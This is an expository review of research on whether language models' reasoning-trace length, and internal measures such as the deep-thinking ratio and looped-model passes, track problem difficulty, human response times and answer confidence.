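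The clearest evidence that training can damage the signal comes from *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), which tested methods that reward a model for being sure of its output, without checking whether the output is right. Between steps 10 and 100 of training, responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049. Training with GRPO, which did check the answers, kept them at about 5,300. Shorter responses earned higher certainty scores however complex the problem was, so training favored brevity even on problems that needed more reasoning. The model also became overconfident. The study didn't measure the AUROC of length, but length can't show which questions were hard if it no longer varies with difficulty.

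### Effort settings

Many providers let users choose how much effort a model puts into its reasoning, but the effect on length varies a lot between models and tasks. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) tested two models and found that the setting barely changed the length of their traces on arithmetic. It had more effect on logic problems, but still much less than the choice of task did. The researchers conclude that the setting works mainly as an upper limit, while training determines how the model divides its tokens between problems. If so, trace length should keep most of its value as a sign of confidence when users change the setting.

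Datta and colleagues' results for gpt-oss-20b show a larger effect. On multiple-choice questions, the model wrote 284 tokens after its last change of answer at medium effort and 584 at high effort. On numerical questions, it wrote 307 and 824. The share of the trace made up by these tokens also rose, from 36% to 47% on multiple-choice questions and from 25% to 40% on numerical ones. A long trace at high effort is therefore weaker evidence that the answer took a long time to settle. When length is used as a signal, traces are best compared within one effort setting, and each setting may need its own cut-off.

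Sometimes a model produces no visible reasoning to measure. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) ran 720 forced-choice trials with Claude Opus 5 at each effort level. The model produced no visible reasoning at low or medium effort, and did so in only 24 trials at high effort. Suppose a model produced reasoning as rarely as this high-effort run on questions with right answers, and got half of them wrong. Even if all 24 traces led to wrong answers, the AUROC for predicting errors from reasoning length would be only 0.53, because nearly all the answers would be tied at zero length.

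When language models work as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps, reasoning can also move out of the trace and into those steps. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that agents took more steps to complete their tasks when reasoning was turned off. For an agent, the counterpart of decision time would therefore have to include the steps as well as any reasoning between them.

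## Do models think longer where people do?

Psychologists have long used response time to measure difficulty, so we can learn what trace length measures by comparing the two on the same questions. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), Andrea Gregor de Varda and colleagues made this comparison on seven tasks. Two were sums, written in digits or in words. The others were syllogisms, judgements of logical consistency, problems about how things are ordered, intuitive judgements about everyday situations, and visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid.

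The main model was DeepSeek-R1. Within individual tasks, the correlation between its trace length on a question and people's average response time ranged from 0.34 to 0.89, with a mean of 0.57. Across task averages, the correlation was 0.97. Five other reasoning models gave similar results.

The second figure, a correlation of 0.97, is based on only seven points, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, at roughly 0.80 to 1.00. The tasks also differ in more than difficulty. For example, a short story takes longer to read than a sum, even when the question about it is easy. The correlations within tasks are therefore better evidence that models write more on the questions people find hard.

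### Three objections and the replies

The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which published the paper, later printed three critical letters with replies from de Varda and colleagues.

Marin Dujmović argued that similar behaviour doesn't imply a similar mechanism: a bird and a car both take longer to cover longer distances, but that doesn't show how either one moves. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were describing how much effort problems demand, not how people or models solve them, and that the match needs explaining whatever the mechanism. Dujmović's objection matters a great deal for theories of the mind, but much less for using trace length as a signal, which only requires that trace length be predictive.

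Yueqing Hu objected that a trace may be "performative scaffolding", text that helps the model produce its next words without recording the computation behind the answer. If so, counting tokens would not measure the work done. The reply was that a trace's length can follow difficulty even if the trace doesn't accurately describe the computation. People's descriptions of their own thinking are not fully reliable either.

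In the third letter, *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) varied how much OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reasoned on six of the tasks, and in one condition removed the reasoning trace altogether. Accuracy hardly changed in five of the six. If the tokens corresponded to the time people need, removing them should have lowered accuracy more. The model also wrote about as much for sums with one-digit numbers as for sums with two-digit numbers, although people took longer on the two-digit sums. Vankov and colleagues suggest that models have simply learned to write more about problems that look hard, because their training data pairs harder problems with longer worked solutions.

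De Varda and colleagues replied that trace length is linked to accuracy and does follow the main sources of difficulty in arithmetic, apart from a minimum length that the model writes even for trivial sums. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, which Hu wrote with Tianhong Wang after the exchange of letters, tested the arithmetic claim with four comparisons, such as adding two numbers or three, and sums with or without carrying. Across two models, two formats and three effort settings, the harder sums got longer traces in 47 of 48 cases. Since the effort setting barely affects trace length on arithmetic, these cases are closer to 16 tests repeated three times than to 48 separate tests. Stronger evidence comes from carrying, which reliably slowed people down when the sums were in digits but not when they were in words. The traces of gpt-oss-120b showed the same difference.

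The two sides may both be right about arithmetic. The differences go in the same direction in 47 of 48 cases, but some of them are small. In the exception, the smaller model wrote no more for two-digit sums written in words than for one-digit ones.

As for learned templates, Hu, Roshan and Varma (*Are More Tokens Rational?*, 2026) gave models records of trials and asked which two variables determined the outcome. Models wrote more when the rule was "one or the other but not both" than when it was a simpler one, such as "both". The prompts had the same format for every rule, so a longer question can't explain the difference.

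Distillation, in which developers train one model to imitate another's traces, also provides evidence against pure imitation. Hu and colleagues found that the average within-task correlation with human response times fell from 0.64 in the original reasoning models to 0.34 in the models that imitated them. If copying long solutions to hard problems were enough to produce the correlation, the imitators should have kept most of it. They kept about half, so imitation may well contribute.

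Even if the training explanation is correct, trace length would still indicate difficulty on problems like those in the training data, but it might not do so on unfamiliar problems.

### The same match at every effort setting

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* mainly set out to test whether the match with people depends on how much a model reasons. The match might improve with more reasoning, or it might peak at medium effort, if low effort makes a model skip necessary steps and high effort makes it reason too long on easy questions.

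For gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, the correlation between the models' reasoning length and people's response times barely changed with reasoning effort. On six of the original tasks, leaving out the visual puzzles, the average within-task correlation was about 0.51 at low, medium and high effort. The between-task correlations were 0.893, 0.887 and 0.892, respectively.

These results are weaker evidence of stability than they seem, because traces that hardly change in length between settings will correlate about equally well with any other measure. The statistical tests were also inconclusive. Their Bayes factors of 0.41 to 0.43 mean the data were only about 2.4 times as likely if effort made no difference as if it did. The study can't show what would happen if a setting doubled or tripled the length of every trace.

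### Taking out the length of the question

Longer questions take people longer to read, and they may also give a model more to write about. People's response times and the model's trace length could therefore be correlated even if neither depended on how hard the question was to answer.

A model could learn which forms of syllogism are difficult and write more about those. Arthur (2026) dealt with this problem in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, a study of 120 people and seven reasoning models. Abductive reasoning means finding the best explanation for incomplete evidence. Each of the 160 items gave the beginning and end of a short story and two possible explanations of what happened in between. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and "they" later have to make something seem like part of the act. The possible explanations are that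 Alec jumped up in front of everyone or that Alec's phone rang during a performance. The second is better, but nothing about the form of the item shows whether the choice is easy or hard.

The length of an item had a correlation of 0.669 with people's response times. To remove its influence, Arthur used a partial correlation. If T is human response time, L is trace length and Q is question length (all as logarithms), then

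partial correlation of T and L = (r_TL − r_TQ × r_LQ) / √[(1 − r_TQ²)(1 − r_LQ²)]

Suppose trace length had a correlation of 0.5 with question length and no other connection with human response time. The ordinary correlation between trace length and response time would then be 0.669 × 0.5, or about 0.33, which could be mistaken for a modest match in difficulty, but the partial correlation controlling for question length would be zero.

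In the actual data, the correlation remained for every model. The partial correlation was 0.552 for gpt-oss-120b, 0.41 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.327 for DeepSeek-R1, and the lowest for any reasoning model was 0.229. The best model explained about 35% of the variation in people's times that wasn't due to noise.

The study doesn't show that reasoning training produces the match. DeepSeek-V3, which has no such training, reached 0.197 when prompted to think step by step. That was lower than R1's figure, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.22).

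People and models also tended to get the same items wrong. People were right 82.5% of the time on items that R1 got right, but only 47.8% of the time on items it got wrong, which is no better than guessing between two options. This is consistent with the same items being hard for both, though some of the items R1 got wrong may just have a doubtful official answer.

The match also improved when Arthur averaged over several attempts. The main results used one attempt per item, with the model always taking the most probable next token. For gpt-oss-20b, sampling tokens at random and averaging the lengths of 25 traces raised the partial correlation from 0.41 to 0.55. If the only difference is that averaging removes noise, then nearly half of the variation in single-trace length, after allowing for question length, was unrelated to the item. For DeepSeek-R1, the improvement was small and not reliable.

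### Choices with no right answer

Reasoning models learn mostly from problems with answers that a program can check, so the match with people might not hold for matters of judgement. *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) tested this with content moderation. 1,854 people each saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose which post in each pair was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs.

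The experiment set the difficulty of each choice in advance. The choice is quick if one post contains a racist slur and the other only a mild insult. If both contain the same slur, people must weigh other details, such as the topic and the replies. People took about 31% longer when the slurs were the same, and the models' reasoning traces were 51% to 306% longer. All the posts had a similar format and length, so the models were probably not just responding to longer questions.

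The correlation between trace length and response time depended on how many decisions went into each average. The table shows the range of correlations across the six models and the highest correlation any predictor could reach given the noise in the human averages.

| What the averages group together | Decisions per average | Correlation | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (single decisions) | 1 | 0.15 to 0.19 | – |
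| Same slurs, topics and user identities | About 6 | 0.35 to 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Same slurs and topics | About 64 | 0.74 to 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Same slurs | About 970 | 0.85 to 0.93 | 0.99 |

When Davidson put decisions into random groups of the same sizes, the correlation stayed between 0.14 and 0.19, so averaging doesn't raise it by itself. Much of the variation in single response times comes from things like distraction that have little to do with the posts, and averaging over similar pairs removes that variation. Trace length is therefore a good predictor of which kinds of choice people find slow, but a very weak predictor of how long a particular person will take over a particular pair.

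Models also agreed with the person less often when their traces were longer. They chose the same post as the person on 75% to 95% of the pairs with the shortest traces, and on 51% to 63% of the pairs with the longest. The second range is not far above the 50% expected by chance. A moderator could use long traces to find decisions that need a second opinion, even without an answer key.

### Made-up words

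*Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) did not find that models think longer where people do. A pseudoword is a string of letters that looks like a word but has no meaning. In one experiment, 60 Italian speakers saw a real word such as "alcolismo" (alcoholism) and chose which of two pseudowords, "enfi" or "mavinchi", was closer to it in meaning. In a second experiment, 60 other people saw a pseudoword and chose between two real words. Each experiment had 50 items.

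The researchers compared people's average response times with the number of reasoning tokens that DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini used under two versions of the prompt. The eight correlations averaged about 0.1, and only one was statistically significant (0.28 for o4-mini, p = 0.046). Eight independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about a third of the time.

With 50 items, a true correlation of 0.3 would reach significance only a little more than half the time. The experiments therefore make a strong correlation unlikely, but they can't rule out one as weak as some in the abductive study.

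The models may have found different items difficult than people did. People get hints about a pseudoword's meaning from its letter patterns, while a language model receives the word as tokens, the pieces into which its software cuts the string. OpenAI's GPT-4o cuts "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", which preserves a real Italian ending meaning "little", but it cuts "silargloipe" into four meaningless pieces. The reasoning models also often gave different answers from people, making the same choice as a given person on only 49% to 59% of trials. If a model has no access to what makes an item hard for people, there is no reason to expect it to slow down on the same items.

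### A hard question or a doubtful answer?

Most of these studies compare a model's trace length with the average time that many people took on the same question. This comparison doesn't show how far to trust a single answer.

Suppose a model answers the same question twice, once after 2,000 tokens and once after 6,000. Both attempts are compared with the same human average response time for that question. So even a close match between trace length and human times across questions doesn't show whether the shorter attempt is more likely to be right. Averaging over 25 traces improves the match because it removes the differences between attempts.

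If models and people take longer on the same questions, that is evidence that a long trace is a sign of a hard question. This helps predict errors, which are more common on hard questions. But a question's difficulty is the same for every attempt at it, so it can't help in choosing between two answers to that question. Testing whether trace length also reflects confidence in a particular answer requires comparing right and wrong attempts at the same question.

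### People who give up and models that carry on

Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, made that comparison with data released by de Varda and colleagues. The main test used 400 visual puzzles and 4,091 human attempts at them. Five reasoning models again tended to write longer traces on puzzles that took people longer, but the relationship was weak, with rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.30.

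To compare attempts at the same puzzle, Wang fitted an equation that can be simplified to

log(duration) = puzzle + system + β × right + γ × right × model

Duration is seconds for people and tokens for models. "Right" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and "model" is 1 for a language model and 0 for a person. The puzzle term accounts for whatever makes a puzzle slow for everyone, and the system term accounts for how wordy each model is overall. After these adjustments, β is the difference between right and wrong attempts for people, and γ is how much that difference changes for models.

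The estimate of γ was −0.66, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.81 to −0.50. Since exp(−0.66) is 0.52, the ratio of the duration of right attempts to that of wrong ones was about half as large for models as for people. The next table shows Wang's separate analyses of people and models, comparing right and wrong attempts at the same question.

| Task | People's right attempts | Models' right attempts |
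|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | 27% longer | 21% shorter |
| Intuitive judgements | 11% longer (not reliable) | 28% shorter |
| Relational problems | 52% longer | 36% longer |

The model figure for relational problems is not robust. Each model made only five to eight errors on them, and when Wang analysed people and models together, the models' right attempts were shorter than their wrong ones, as in the other two tasks.

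On any given visual puzzle, people take longer on right answers than on wrong ones. But they also solve more of the easier puzzles, which take less time. The two effects nearly cancel, so in the pooled data people's right and wrong attempts seem to take about the same time.

Wang's explanation is that people often abandon a puzzle when they see no way forward, while models keep writing. A solver should take another step only if

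expected improvement in the answer − cost of the step > 0

Time on a puzzle can reflect confidence, like the time a rat waits for water after a choice, because people who expect to succeed stay longer. For example, half of the people who try a puzzle might have a promising idea within 30 seconds, work on it for another three minutes and usually succeed. If the others stop at 30 seconds and submit a poor guess, right answers will be much slower than wrong ones. By contrast, if a solver continues until it has an answer it accepts or runs out of room, its failures will include all the longest attempts.

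The records of people's actions partly support this account. Among wrong attempts, the fastest quarter involved a median of 16 changes to the grid and the slowest quarter 79. Some people gave up early, while others worked hard and still failed. When Wang adjusted for the number of changes, the extra time on right answers fell by about half. But drawing a complete solution takes time, so some of that extra time may have been spent drawing rather than thinking.

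The data also don't identify the participants, so we can't tell whether a given person takes longer when they succeed or whether careful people are both slower and more accurate. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* found a similar pattern on the Wason task, a difficult logic puzzle in which people pick the cards that would test a rule. It also compared different people, and those who answered more slowly did better than chance when the rules were realistic, although overall performance was poor.

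The evidence on models has a similar gap. Each model contributed one trace per puzzle, so the evidence compares a model that solved the puzzle with a different model that failed, and a more capable model might need fewer steps. Mallappa's study of mathematical problems avoids this difficulty by sampling one model 16 times on each problem, and it also found shorter traces for right answers.

Failed traces also differed from successful ones in content. On the visual puzzles, wrong traces contained about 0.4 more hedging phrases, such as "wait" or "let me reconsider", per thousand characters, after controlling for trace length, puzzle and model. On relational problems, wrong traces contained more repetition. DeepSeek-V3, the model without reasoning training, also wrote more when it was wrong on relational problems, so reasoning training can't be the only reason models write more when they are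 wrong.

Thinking longer takes a person more time and effort, but a model's training may not have penalised extra tokens. If this explains the difference between people and models, training that rewards short traces might make models abandon hopeless attempts sooner. Their failures could then become shorter than their successes, as people's were on the visual puzzles, and a long trace from such a model on a hard question would suggest that its answer is right.

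## Evidence accumulation and computation inside neural networks

In models of human response times, deciding takes time because noisy evidence has to build up to a bound. A language model's reasoning could get longer on hard questions for different reasons. To test this, researchers can give a language model evidence one piece at a time, much as the moving-dots experiments did with people, and measure how much each piece affects the answer.

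### Counting letters one at a time

*Counting on Thinking* (Xue, Wilson and Xiong, 2026) used letters instead of dots. Seven language models saw a sequence of capital letters, one per turn of a conversation, and chose which of two target letters had appeared more often. The standard sequence had 40 letters, 22 of one target and 18 of the other. Other conditions changed the length to 20 or 60 letters, made the counts closer or further apart, or mixed in letters that the models had to ignore. The researchers filled in the reply "WAIT" at every turn before the last. After the last letter, each model answered directly in one run and reasoned first in another run of the same conversation.

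A single running number is enough to solve the task. Call the targets A and B, and let x_i be +1 if letter i is A, −1 if it is B and 0 if it is anything else. Then

z_i = z_(i−1) + x_i, starting from z_0 = 0

The answer is A if the final total is positive and B if it is negative. The total resembles the running total in the drift-diffusion model, except that accumulation stops at the end of the sequence rather than at a bound.

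To see how the models really used the letters, the researchers fitted the equation

y = b + w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_T x_T

Here y is how strongly the model preferred A to B at the end, b is any constant preference, and T is the number of letters. Each w is an integration weight, which measures how much a letter at that position changed the final preference. A model that counts correctly gives every position the same weight.

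When the models answered directly, the last few letters had by far the most weight. The first had a little extra weight, and most of those in between had hardly any. This is a poor strategy, because someone who counted only the last five letters of a standard sequence would be right about 60% of the time.

The researchers scored each answer by −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right letter. Lower scores are better, and giving each letter 50% scores 0.69. The direct answers averaged worse than 0.69 in every condition except the two with the widest margins. They may still have been right more often than not, because the score also penalizes overconfidence. A model that is right 60% of the time but always gives its choice a probability of 90% averages 0.98.

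Reasoning improved the score at every sequence length and every margin, and made the weights nearly equal. In the traces the researchers examined, the models went back through the letters, wrote down counts and sometimes checked them. The models therefore seem to add up the evidence in the written trace after all of it has arrived, whereas people watching moving dots are thought to add it up as it arrives. Xue and colleagues didn't search the models' internal states for a count, so they can't rule out that one already existed and that direct answers failed to use it. The models were also fairly small, using at most 12 billion parameters per token, so larger ones may count better without reasoning.

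In a second experiment, the models played ten 20-letter games in one conversation, without reasoning and with feedback after each game on whether they had been right. Over the ten games, their answers became more confident but worse, and they gave the last letter even more weight. They could answer before the end of a sequence, but in about 88% of games they waited for all 20 letters. There was no penalty for waiting, so this doesn't show what they would do if there were one.

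### More letters or closer counts?

In every model, the reasoning got much longer as the number of letters increased. It also got longer as the counts got closer, but this effect was weaker. Adding irrelevant letters made little difference.

The weak effect of closeness is not in itself evidence against a bound, because a bound can produce an effect that modest. Suppose an observer draws letters from an endless stream and stops when one target letter has appeared five more times than the other. If the more common letter makes up 60% of the stream, the widest margin in the experiment, this takes about 19 letters on average. If it makes up 52.5%, the narrowest margin, it takes about 25.

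The effect of the number of letters is harder to explain with a bound. An observer who stops when one target is five ahead ignores the later letters, so extending the sequence from 40 to 60 letters should add little time. The longer sequences also had wider margins, with 33 against 27 in a 60-letter sequence and 11 against 9 in a 20-letter one. The nearly equal weights also suggest that the models processed the whole list, because stopping early would give the later letters less weight.

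Trace length in this task therefore mainly measures how much work there was to do. It can still reflect doubt, because counting sometimes goes wrong and a close result is a good reason to count again. When the counts are 21 and 19, misreading a single A as a B produces a tie, but when they are 24 and 16 it takes four such mistakes.

Suppose a model writes 10 tokens per letter and recounts whenever the totals are within two of each other. A 60-letter sequence with a clear winner then takes 600 tokens, and a close 20-letter sequence takes 400. Treating longer traces as less confident would rank these two in the wrong order. Among sequences of the same length, however, the longer traces would be the ones where the model recounted.

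### A network built to gather evidence

Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024), in *The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making*, took the opposite approach and built evidence accumulation into an image-recognition network. An ordinary image network processes a picture once and always gives the same answer, whereas RTNet processes it repeatedly. RTNet draws its connection strengths at random for each pass, from ranges learned in training, so the same picture produces slightly different scores every time.

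RTNet keeps a running total of the scores for each possible answer and chooses the first answer whose total reaches a bound. The number of passes serves as the response time, and the totals at the moment of choice are used to measure confidence. RTNet is a race model whose evidence comes from real images, so it can make predictions about individual images that nobody has tested before.

The researchers compared RTNet with 60 people who identified handwritten digits from 1 to 8, blurred by visual noise and shown for 300 milliseconds. Half the pictures were noisier than the rest, and the instructions stressed either speed or accuracy. People also rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The researchers trained 60 copies of RTNet and adjusted the noise and the bound until the copies were about as accurate as the people. This adjustment built in the match in average accuracy, but not the patterns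 in response time and confidence.

Those patterns resembled the human ones. RTNet was slower on noisier digits and when it was wrong, and more confident when it was right. Lowering its decision bound made it faster and slightly less accurate. It also had a long tail of slow responses. When shown the same picture twice, it changed its answer 20% of the time, compared with 36% for people.

RTNet also predicted which individual pictures people would find hard. As a benchmark, the researchers measured how well the average of the other 59 people's results predicted each person's results. RTNet's correlations with individual people reached 80% of that benchmark for response time, 65% for confidence and 63% for accuracy, well above those of three other networks that can vary their processing time.

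One of those three, MSDNet, shows that letting a network stop early is not enough to make speed a sign of accuracy. MSDNet classifies a picture from an early layer if the picture looks easy, and continues to deeper layers if it doesn't. Its errors were faster than its right answers because most of the errors came from early layers.

Shekhar, Fung and colleagues (2025) later used RTNet to study how people judge their confidence, in *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation*. They fitted seven rules to people's confidence ratings from the digit task. The best rule based confidence on the gap between the two highest totals, which extends the balance of evidence from two options to eight. On average, this rule was about 340 times more likely than the second-best rule. It also fitted far better than the Bayesian rule, which defines confidence as the probability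 that the chosen answer is right.

All seven rules exaggerated the difference in confidence between hurried and careful answers. With the best rule, RTNet's average confidence rose from 3.16 under speed instructions to 3.58 under accuracy instructions, because a higher bound gives the gap more time to grow. People's ratings hardly changed, from 3.31 to 3.33, though the researchers note that this is unusual and that other experiments have found more confidence under accuracy instructions. None of the rules included elapsed time. A time penalty would lower confidence in the slower answers, which might bring the model closer to these ratings.

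*RTify* (Cheng et al., 2024) describes a way to fit recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back into later steps, directly to human response times. A network trained only to balance speed against accuracy, without any human data, also accounted well for people's response times.

### Why researchers count tokens

A standard transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, generates each token with one pass through a fixed stack of layers, whether the token is an obvious "the" or the result of a difficult sum. The amount of computation per token grows somewhat as the text gets longer, because there are more earlier tokens to take into account, but it doesn't depend on how hard the next token is.

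Such a model can therefore spend more computation on a question only by writing more tokens. A 2,000-token trace takes roughly ten times as much computation as a 200-token one, so token count is the obvious measure of effort. *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, described below, looks for a finer measure inside the model's stack of layers. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* suggests that such measures may capture effort better than token count does.

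### The layer at which a prediction settles

A transformer normally turns the output of its last layer into probabilities for the next token. Researchers can apply the same conversion to earlier layers to see what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, used this to find the layer at which each prediction settles. They measured how far the prediction at layer l, written p_l, was from the final prediction p_L:

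distance = H((p_l + p_L)/2) − H(p_l)/2 − H(p_L)/2

H is entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. The distance is zero when the two predictions are identical. A prediction settles at the first layer where the distance falls to 0.5 or less. A "deep-thinking token" is one whose prediction settles only in roughly the last 15% of layers, which means layer 31 or later in a 36-layer model. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of such tokens in an answer.

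The model's prediction usually settles in an early layer for words like "and", but tends to settle in a late layer for a number that follows an equals sign. Late settling means that the prediction kept changing until near the end. It does not mean more computation, because the model runs all of its layers in either case.

The researchers tested eight versions of reasoning models on four sets of difficult mathematics and science questions, with 25 answers to each question. For each of the 32 combinations of model and question set, they sorted the answers into five equal groups by a signal, such as trace length, and calculated how strongly the signal correlated with accuracy across the groups. In the table, self-certainty measures how far the model's token probabilities are from equal.

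| Signal | Average correlation with accuracy | Combinations with the opposite sign |
|---|---|---|
| Deep-thinking ratio | 0.69 | 2 of 32 |
| Self-certainty | 0.61 | 3 of 32 |
| Shorter trace | 0.59 | 3 of 32 |

The deep-thinking ratio did best by a small margin. The exceptions for trace length all came from gpt-oss-120b at its low effort setting, where longer traces were more accurate on three of the four question sets.

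These correlations may overstate the strength of all three signals, because averaging over large groups hides how much individual answers vary. If accuracy in the five groups were 68%, 69%, 70%, 71% and 72%, the correlation would be 1, but the AUROC for single answers would be only about 0.52. The correlations therefore don't show how reliably the ratio identifies a wrong answer.

In a more practical test, Chen and colleagues used the ratio to choose among 48 answers to the same question. They took a majority vote among the half with the highest ratios and compared it with a vote among all 48. For the medium-effort version of gpt-oss-120b, accuracy rose from 92.7% to 94.7% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and from 73.8% to 74.7% on the science questions in GPQA. Voting among the shortest half lowered accuracy to 87.3% on AIME and 73.3% on GPQA. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the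 two-point gain there is less than one extra problem.

The vote needed only the first 50 tokens of each answer to calculate the ratio. This roughly halved the computation, because the model could stop generating half of the answers at that point. After 50 tokens, a model has barely started on a competition problem, so the ratio can't be measuring how much work the whole answer took, but it may reflect how the attempt begins. Differences in length can't have affected the ratios, because every prefix was equally long.

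Length, by contrast, may have contributed to the correlations. The researchers noticed that when the model repeated a number it had already written, the number tended to appear in earlier layers. A long trace that keeps returning to the same results could therefore have a low deep-thinking ratio partly because it is repetitive.

Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) faced a similar problem with another internal measure in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*. As a model writes, the numbers that make up its internal state change, and we can think of these changes as a path. The researchers measured how direct this path was by dividing the straight-line distance from start to finish by the total distance travelled. Longer paths tend to be less direct for purely mathematical reasons. A random walk with four times as many steps is about half as direct.

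After the researchers corrected for trace length, harder problems had more direct internal paths in most cases. Without the correction, their paths seemed less direct because their traces were longer. On programming problems, the typical correlation between difficulty and directness was 0.41 for reasoning models and −0.04 for similar models without reasoning training. On logic problems, it was about 0.25 for both. The internal path therefore contains information about difficulty that trace length does not. But the study measured how hard each problem was for models in general, and did not test whether the path could distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same problem.

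### Repeating layers until a stopping test is met

Looped language models come closer to having a decision time for each token. They pass their internal state through the same block of layers several times before producing a token, so the number of passes can vary without adding any text. Two of the best known are Ouro, trained with four passes, and Huginn, trained with a varying number that averaged 32.

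Ouro has a learned exit gate. After pass t, the gate gives a probability λ_t of stopping at that point if the model has not stopped already. The chance of having stopped by then is

1 − (1 − λ_1)(1 − λ_2) … (1 − λ_t)

The model stops when the cumulative probability of stopping reaches a chosen threshold. If the gate gives 20%, 50% and 60% on the first three passes, each applied to the probability that remains, the total rises to 20%, then 60%, then 84%, so a threshold of 80% ends the process after the third pass. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) explains that the developers trained the gate partly on whether another pass would improve the prediction. Huginn uses a simpler test and stops when its predicted probabilities hardly change from one pass to the next.

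Neither Ouro's rule nor Huginn's test requires one answer to be well ahead, although Ouro's rule resembles a bound on evidence. A prediction that settles at 51% against 49% can pass Huginn's test as easily as one that settles at 99% against 1%. In the drift-diffusion model, a 51% to 49% split would still be far from either bound. A small number of passes is therefore not designed to be a sign of confidence, though it could turn out to be one in practice.

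The number of passes doesn't yet correspond to real time in Ouro either. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026) notes that Ouro's released code runs every pass for every token and only then chooses which pass to read the result from.

In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) found little sign that harder problems need more passes, as we would expect if extra passes were like extra decision time. For eight looped models, they recorded the pass after which the most likely next token never changed again. In six of the models, 76% to 89% of answer tokens had settled after one pass. Only Huginn's tokens settled gradually, with a third settled after one pass and 90% after eight to eleven.

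The average number of times the leading token changed differed by less than 0.08 between the easiest and hardest levels of a set of math problems. This may be because a written solution breaks a hard problem into many easy tokens, so difficulty increases the number of tokens the model writes rather than the time each one takes to settle.

The number of passes does matter when a model has to do several steps of work without writing them down. *SanSi* (2026) tested a looped model on logic puzzles where each step depends on the one before. The model stayed at least 75% accurate on puzzles of up to three steps with one pass, six with two, and eleven with four. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that harder tasks took Ouro more passes, although most of the process was complete by the third. When Ouro added 47 and 38, "eighty" appeared in its internal state from the second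 pass, but the answer settled only in the fourth. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026) found that later passes in a small looped network stayed relevant for longer on hard examples. In these results, the number of passes looks like trace length in the letter task, where more steps of work took longer.

The exit gates also tend to signal a stop long after the decision. Olszowiec and colleagues ran the Ouro models for six passes and found that the gate did so three to four passes after the leading token had settled. In another model, LoopUS, the delay was nearly 17 passes. Most of the change in the probabilities came after the leading token was fixed. Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, explain how the scores for different answers can keep changing without changing which answer leads. For example, an update may raise all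 the scores together or widen the leading answer's margin.

Extra passes can also make confidence less reliable. Olszowiec and colleagues tested how well each pass predicted the next token of the prompt. In the smaller basic Ouro model, accuracy peaked at 60.5% and fell to 58.0% after six passes, while the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from a low of 5.7 percentage points to 8.7. In the versions of Ouro trained for reasoning, this gap grew from 13 or 14 points after one pass to between 18 and 21 after six. Because the test didn't involve solving problems, it doesn't show that extra passes make Ouro's answers to questions worse.

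Pagadala (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, used the smaller Ouro model to compare stopping tests on 8,517 multiple-choice questions. One test was a classifier trained to predict whether the current answer would stay the same through all the remaining passes. With settings chosen under a strict limit on lost accuracy, the classifier saved 5.3 percentage points more of the computation than Ouro's gate did. With a looser limit, the gate saved 2.2 points more. The classifier had no detectable advantage over checking how much the answer probabilities had changed since the previous pass. On a set of questions about social situations that it had not been trained on, the classifier stopped too early and lost 3.3 points of accuracy.

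This classifier predicts whether an answer will change, and a model can settle on a wrong answer as firmly as on a right one, so even a perfect version would not measure confidence in the sense that matters here. Pagadala scored the tests by the passes they saved and the accuracy they lost, and those scores don't show whether answers that took more passes were wrong more often. Researchers could check this by calculating an AUROC for the number of passes, as they already do for trace length, using questions that need the same number of steps.
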